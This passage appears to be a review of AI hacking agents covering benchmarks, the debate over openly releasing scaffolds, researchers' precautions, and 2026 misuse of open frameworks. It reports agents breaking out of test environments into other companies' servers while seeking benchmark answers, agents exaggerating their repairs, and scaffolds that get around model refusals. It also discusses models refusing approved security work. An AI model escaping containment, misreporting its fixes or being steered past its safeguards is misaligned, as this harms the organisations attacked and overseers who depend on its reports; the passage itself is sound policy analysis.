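Much of the evidence behind those verdicts is now out of date. The first edition stated that AI models could not beat human experts and that no published system had broken into a real network on its own. The second, which covered research up to December 2025, reported that AI systems could not reliably carry out long attacks because they lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. One system had placed in the top 3 percent of a high-school-level CTF but solved nothing in a professional one. The judgement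 about long attacks became outdated two months later, when Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack.

Bengio and colleagues also knew of no real cyberattack that an AI system had carried out from start to finish. In the closest case, an AI developer reported that its models had done 80 to 90 percent of the work in an intrusion. Heldt and colleagues recount that in July 2026, OpenAI agents running with reduced safeguards exploited previously unknown flaws and broke into servers belonging to OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. The agents were looking for answers to a benchmark, and no criminal directed them.

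The reports' points about defenders have held up better. Bengio and colleagues say that hospitals, power companies and other critical services have no standard way to check the quality of AI security tools, while attackers don't need one. Such checks matter because the agents have exaggerated their own repairs. Bengio and colleagues also expect the balance between attackers and defenders to depend partly on who is allowed to use which models.

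Some developers have since acted on Guo and colleagues' first condition, early access for defenders. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, and OpenAI has a special access programme for security work. But the models that solved RAND's challenges were already publicly available. The second condition, AI-written patches that defenders can trust, looks further away. GPT-6 Sol, which Heldt and colleagues ran through OpenAI's programme, scored an average of less than 0.3 out of 1 for its repairs to the nonpublic software.

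## Should offensive agents be released openly?

A company can restrict access to a model such as Mythos Preview because the model runs on the company's own servers. But many of the offensive agents that researchers build are scaffolds, and once a scaffold is published, anyone can copy it and connect it to a model of their choice. Publishing a scaffold is therefore hard to undo, and researchers disagree about when to do it.

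### The case for release

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, published their agent ARTEMIS and explained why. Penetration testing means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They give four reasons, following earlier arguments by the teams behind Cybench and a related benchmark, BountyBench:

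- Offensive agents are dual-use, so defenders can test their systems with the same tool that attackers would use.
- One more agent adds little risk, because others have already published similar work and such tools are easy to build.
- Regulators need evidence of what agents can do.
- Other researchers need to be able to check and repeat the work.

The first reason shows only that attackers and defenders can both use an agent, so Lin and colleagues add that many defenders currently have nothing comparable. Human testers are expensive and cannot test a network continuously, while commercial agents such as XBOW are closed and inaccessible to many organisations.

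To find out whether an open agent could fill that gap, they ran ARTEMIS on a university network of about 8,000 machines and compared it with ten security professionals and six existing agents. Participants earned points for the seriousness and technical difficulty of the flaws they found. One version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, and 9 of its 11 reports were valid. The university fixed all the flaws before the paper came out.

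The cost advantage is less clear. The version of ARTEMIS that came second combined several models and cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional at $60. The abstract compares that $60 with the $18 an hour of a different version, which ran entirely on GPT-5. The $18 version outscored five of the ten professionals, but only 55 percent of its reports were valid, so a small organisation using it would still need somebody who could tell the real flaws from the false ones. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked.

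The argument from reproducibility is stronger. *Cybench* points out that the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI had run tests on similar puzzles without publishing them, so nobody else could repeat the tests. EnIGMA's release allowed outside scrutiny, such as Lee and colleagues' tests.

Open tools also keep working when a company's safeguards block a legitimate user. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) report in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's servers, the company tried to investigate with Anthropic's Opus. The model refused because of its cybersecurity safeguards, so Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model. Models sometimes refuse even approved users. For *MOBILECYBENCH*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's special access for security work when they asked agents to attack Android apps in a test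 environment, but Claude Opus 4.8 still refused in 25 percent of its runs and Opus 5 in 42 percent.

### The case for holding back

Some researchers have kept their agents private. Lin and colleagues cite several examples, including *LLM Agents Can Autonomously Hack Websites* and *Teams of LLM Agents Can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

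Happe and colleagues explain why the usual compromise in security research works badly for agents. A researcher who finds a flaw can tell the software's maker, wait for a patch and then publish. An agent is not tied to one flaw, so there is no single maker to warn and no patch to wait for. The EnIGMA team's notice to AI companies was perhaps the nearest equivalent, but those companies could change only their own models.

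Happe and colleagues also apply the medical principle "first, do no harm". By that standard, researchers should withhold a tool if it helps attackers much more than it helps defenders. This is difficult to judge because researchers have to decide before anyone has used the tool.

Defenders can sometimes benefit without an open release. Access to Mythos Preview is restricted, yet Zhang and colleagues note that Mozilla credited it with finding 271 vulnerabilities fixed in a single version of Firefox. But restricted access helps only the organisations that a company lets in, and Mozilla is much better placed to get access than a small hospital.

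Zhang and colleagues, who found 23 previously unreported vulnerabilities in 13 Android apps, released only part of their work. They published the test environments and the 495 automatic checks that detect a successful attack, so others can repeat the test. They withheld the agents' exploits and run logs, along with details of flaws that were not yet public. Partial release was easier for them because they had tested existing coding agents. When the new contribution is an agent, withholding it also removes much of what other researchers would want to check.

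### What other researchers built with EnIGMA

The claim that releasing an agent adds little risk depends on what people do with it afterward. The best-documented reuse of EnIGMA is by researchers at Monash University and Amazon, who used its scaffold to train open-weight models to hack. They thanked the EnIGMA team for publishing it.

In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo and colleagues started with writeups, the accounts that CTF players publish of how they solved a challenge. They collected 6,188, covering 4,610 challenges. Many of the original challenges no longer run, so the researchers used two copies of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, to act them out:

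1. One copy played the hacker. It saw the challenge but not the writeup or the flag, and issued commands in EnIGMA's format.
2. The other played the computer. It had the writeup and the flag, and it made up a plausible result for each command. If the hacker got stuck, it could add a short hint.
3. The researchers kept only attempts that reached the right flag and passed checks on their format and their consistency with the writeup.

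They then trained other models on 9,464 of these attempts. Every result in them was invented, as in soliloquizing, but here the invented results were useful for training.

In CTF-Dojo, Zhuo and colleagues used real challenges instead. They got 658 of them running, had models attempt them with an extended version of EnIGMA's scaffold, and trained on only 486 successful attempts. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model that can run on a single high-end graphics processor, and for two models without this training. All of them used the extended scaffold.

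| Model | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench | All 323 challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, original | 65.9% | 4.7% | 5.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-32B after Cyber-Zero | 82.4% | 13.5% | 17.5% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3-32B after CTF-Dojo | 83.5% | 10.4% | 17.5% | 31.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.5% | 6.2% | 27.5% | 30.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 16.7% | 25.0% | 37.2% |

Cyber-Zero training raised the number of solved challenges from about 71 to 108. The trained model did slightly better overall than DeepSeek-V3, which had produced its training data, probably because the writeups supplied knowledge that DeepSeek-V3 lacked. It performed nearly as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model EnIGMA used for its best results. Most of what it solved were still high-school challenges.

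The change matters because Anthropic can monitor people who use Claude and cut them off, but nobody can do that to someone running Qwen on their own hardware. Both papers acknowledge that their methods could make it easier to train offensive agents.

### Is the added risk really small?

EnIGMA's contribution to this was probably modest. The writeups and the original models were already public, and Zhuo and colleagues could have used another scaffold with some extra work. Wei and colleagues improved an open-weight model with little compute, using New York University's older scaffold. Judged as a single release, EnIGMA fits Lin and colleagues' claim fairly well.

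The claim's weakness is that it compares each release with everything already published. As more agents become public, each new one seems to add less, even while the total risk grows. EnIGMA, Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo could each have claimed to add little, yet each project made the next one easier.

Lin and colleagues' own results also suggest that a good scaffold can make a model much better at hacking. GPT-5 outscored five professionals when run in ARTEMIS, two in OpenAI's Codex and none in the scaffold from Cybench. Claude Code refused the task, but the same underlying model never refused in ARTEMIS, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the scaffold and its instructions. Anyone who downloads ARTEMIS therefore gets a way around some of the models' safeguards as well as a better hacking tool.

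A CTF benchmark would not have shown this difference. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 48.6 percent of challenges with ARTEMIS and 45.9 percent with the older scaffold, a gap that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. They think ARTEMIS helps mainly with planning and carrying out long tasks on large networks, which short puzzles hardly test. Researchers may therefore underestimate the risk of releasing an agent if they judge it by CTF scores.

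The risk can also grow after publication, so an agent that was harmless when released may not remain so. Happe and colleagues point out that users can replace the model in a scaffold with a newer one, and the original researchers can't control this. Their example is Cochise, a penetration-testing agent whose reported success rate rose 16- to 25-fold with newer models.

Better models could also make specialised scaffolds less important. If ordinary coding agents can already do the work, as RAND's tests with Claude Code suggest, withholding a research scaffold protects less. How much a scaffold adds therefore depends on the task and the model, and Lin and colleagues don't give enough evidence for a general claim that the added risk is small.

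### What researchers do about the risk

Happe and Cito (2025), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, audited how researchers deal with these problems in practice. The current version covers 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that present penetration-testing agents. It excludes agents that solve only standard CTF puzzles, so its figures do not cover EnIGMA or the agents most like it.

| What the paper reports | Share of 54 papers |
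|---|---|
| Protects the test environment from the agent | 91% |
| Recognises that the agent is dual-use | 57% |
| Released the code | 39% |
| Takes a concrete step against misuse | 15% |
| Withheld the code or limited access for security reasons | 7% |

Concrete steps included limiting access, reporting new vulnerabilities and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. General advice, such as keeping systems up to date, did not count. Counting it raises the share from 15 to 33 percent.

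Part of the gap may be due to incomplete reporting. Another 43 percent of papers did not mention whether the code was available, and some of those teams may have withheld it out of caution. When Happe and Cito counted all of these papers as having taken a precaution against misuse, along with every paper that gave general advice, the total was still only 70 percent.

Papers that released code or prompts were more likely than the rest to recognise dual use (70 percent compared with 44 percent) and to offer defenders some advice. But researchers rarely considered how the risk might change, and only two of the 54 papers said that better models would make their agent more open to abuse. Nine papers described deliberately getting around a model's safeguards, and none mentioned reporting this to the model's developer.

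Six major security conferences now have ethics requirements and may reject papers that do not meet them. USENIX Security, for example, asks researchers to list their precautions or state which risks remain. Happe and Cito doubt that such rules will be enough, because researchers can satisfy most of them by describing a danger without doing anything about it. The rules also do not cover machine-learning conferences such as ICML, where EnIGMA appeared.

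### Building agents but keeping them contained

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, take a middle position. They argue that AI attacks are inevitable and that safeguards built into models will not stop attackers who run and retrain models themselves. Defenders therefore need offensive agents of their own to learn how attacks will unfold. But Zhuo and colleagues do not want everyone to have the strongest ones, and they propose three controls:

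- Developers would test each version of an agent, and its measured ability would determine who could use it and where.
- Offensive agents would work only in audited test ranges, copies of real systems that are cut off from the internet and log every action.
- Developers would use what the agents discovered to build purely defensive ones, which they could release. These would detect attacks, find the causes of flaws and suggest repairs.

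The lead researcher, Terry Yue Zhuo, also led Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo, whose code is public. Publishing that code is consistent with the proposal if those models are weak enough for open release, but the proposal does not set the capability level at which restrictions apply, and most real cases would depend on that level.

Separating defensive agents from offensive ones may also be difficult. An agent that explains the cause of a flaw gives an attacker much of what they need to exploit it. Attackers already learn about flaws by studying published patches, which is one reason Guo and colleagues expect attackers to have a short-term advantage. Releasing only defensive agents would still withhold the ability to carry out a whole attack.

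Containment can fail too. Happe and colleagues report that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from their test environments and broke into outside services. If two of the best-funded AI companies could not contain their agents, a university group would probably struggle to contain its own. Zhuo and colleagues recognise the difficulty and call for strict network isolation, but building accurate copies of real systems to that standard is expensive. The small organisations that Lin and colleagues wanted to help would therefore have to rely on whatever defensive agents others released.

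### Misuse of open tools in autumn 2026

By autumn 2026, criminals and other hackers were using openly available agents in real attacks. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the FBI warned on 13 November about Artex, an open-source framework that hackers had used against organisations around the world. In some cases, they went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. The security company CrowdStrike saw one group use Artex to target more than 200 organisations in 11 days.

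Chinese-speaking hackers used another open-source framework, Cairn, in 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September, according to the security company Palo Alto Networks. Google separately reported an intrusion in the American aerospace sector that involved Cairn.

Both frameworks automate work that hackers used to do themselves. The user supplies a target and a goal, and the agents plan the attack, look for weaknesses and try possible ways in. They share what they find and change their approach when something fails, so they can keep working with little supervision. John Hultquist of Google told Sabin that their suspicious activity may make them easier to detect, but that a thief may only need to take something valuable before defenders respond.

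These attacks weaken the argument that open agents are too unreliable to do harm. They do not show how much open release mattered, since some of the hackers might have built their own tools or used ordinary coding agents. Sabin also quotes Sam Rubin of Palo Alto Networks, who says open-weight models are getting close to the abilities of the best closed ones. Some of the danger therefore comes from the models rather than the frameworks.

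Sabin's article does not mention EnIGMA. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) lists the five tools that Italian and Swiss authorities named in their warnings about automated attacks: Artex, Cairn, CyberStrikeAI, PentAGI and DeepSeek Harness. EnIGMA is not one of them, and it would be a poor choice for such attacks because its makers designed it to solve one puzzle at a time.

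CyberStrikeAI shows how little a developer can do to prevent misuse after release. The Chinese security company ThreatBook bought this open-source penetration-testing platform in late September 2026. Its project page told people to use it only on systems they owned or had permission to test, but Kaspersky, a Russian security company, linked it to a campaign against educational organisations in Africa and Latin America in which attackers took control of entire networks.

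At the end of November, ThreatBook discontinued the tool and removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub. By then, users had copied the project there more than 1,300 times. ThreatBook warned people not to trust copies that appeared elsewhere, but The Hacker News found that some independent copies were still online.
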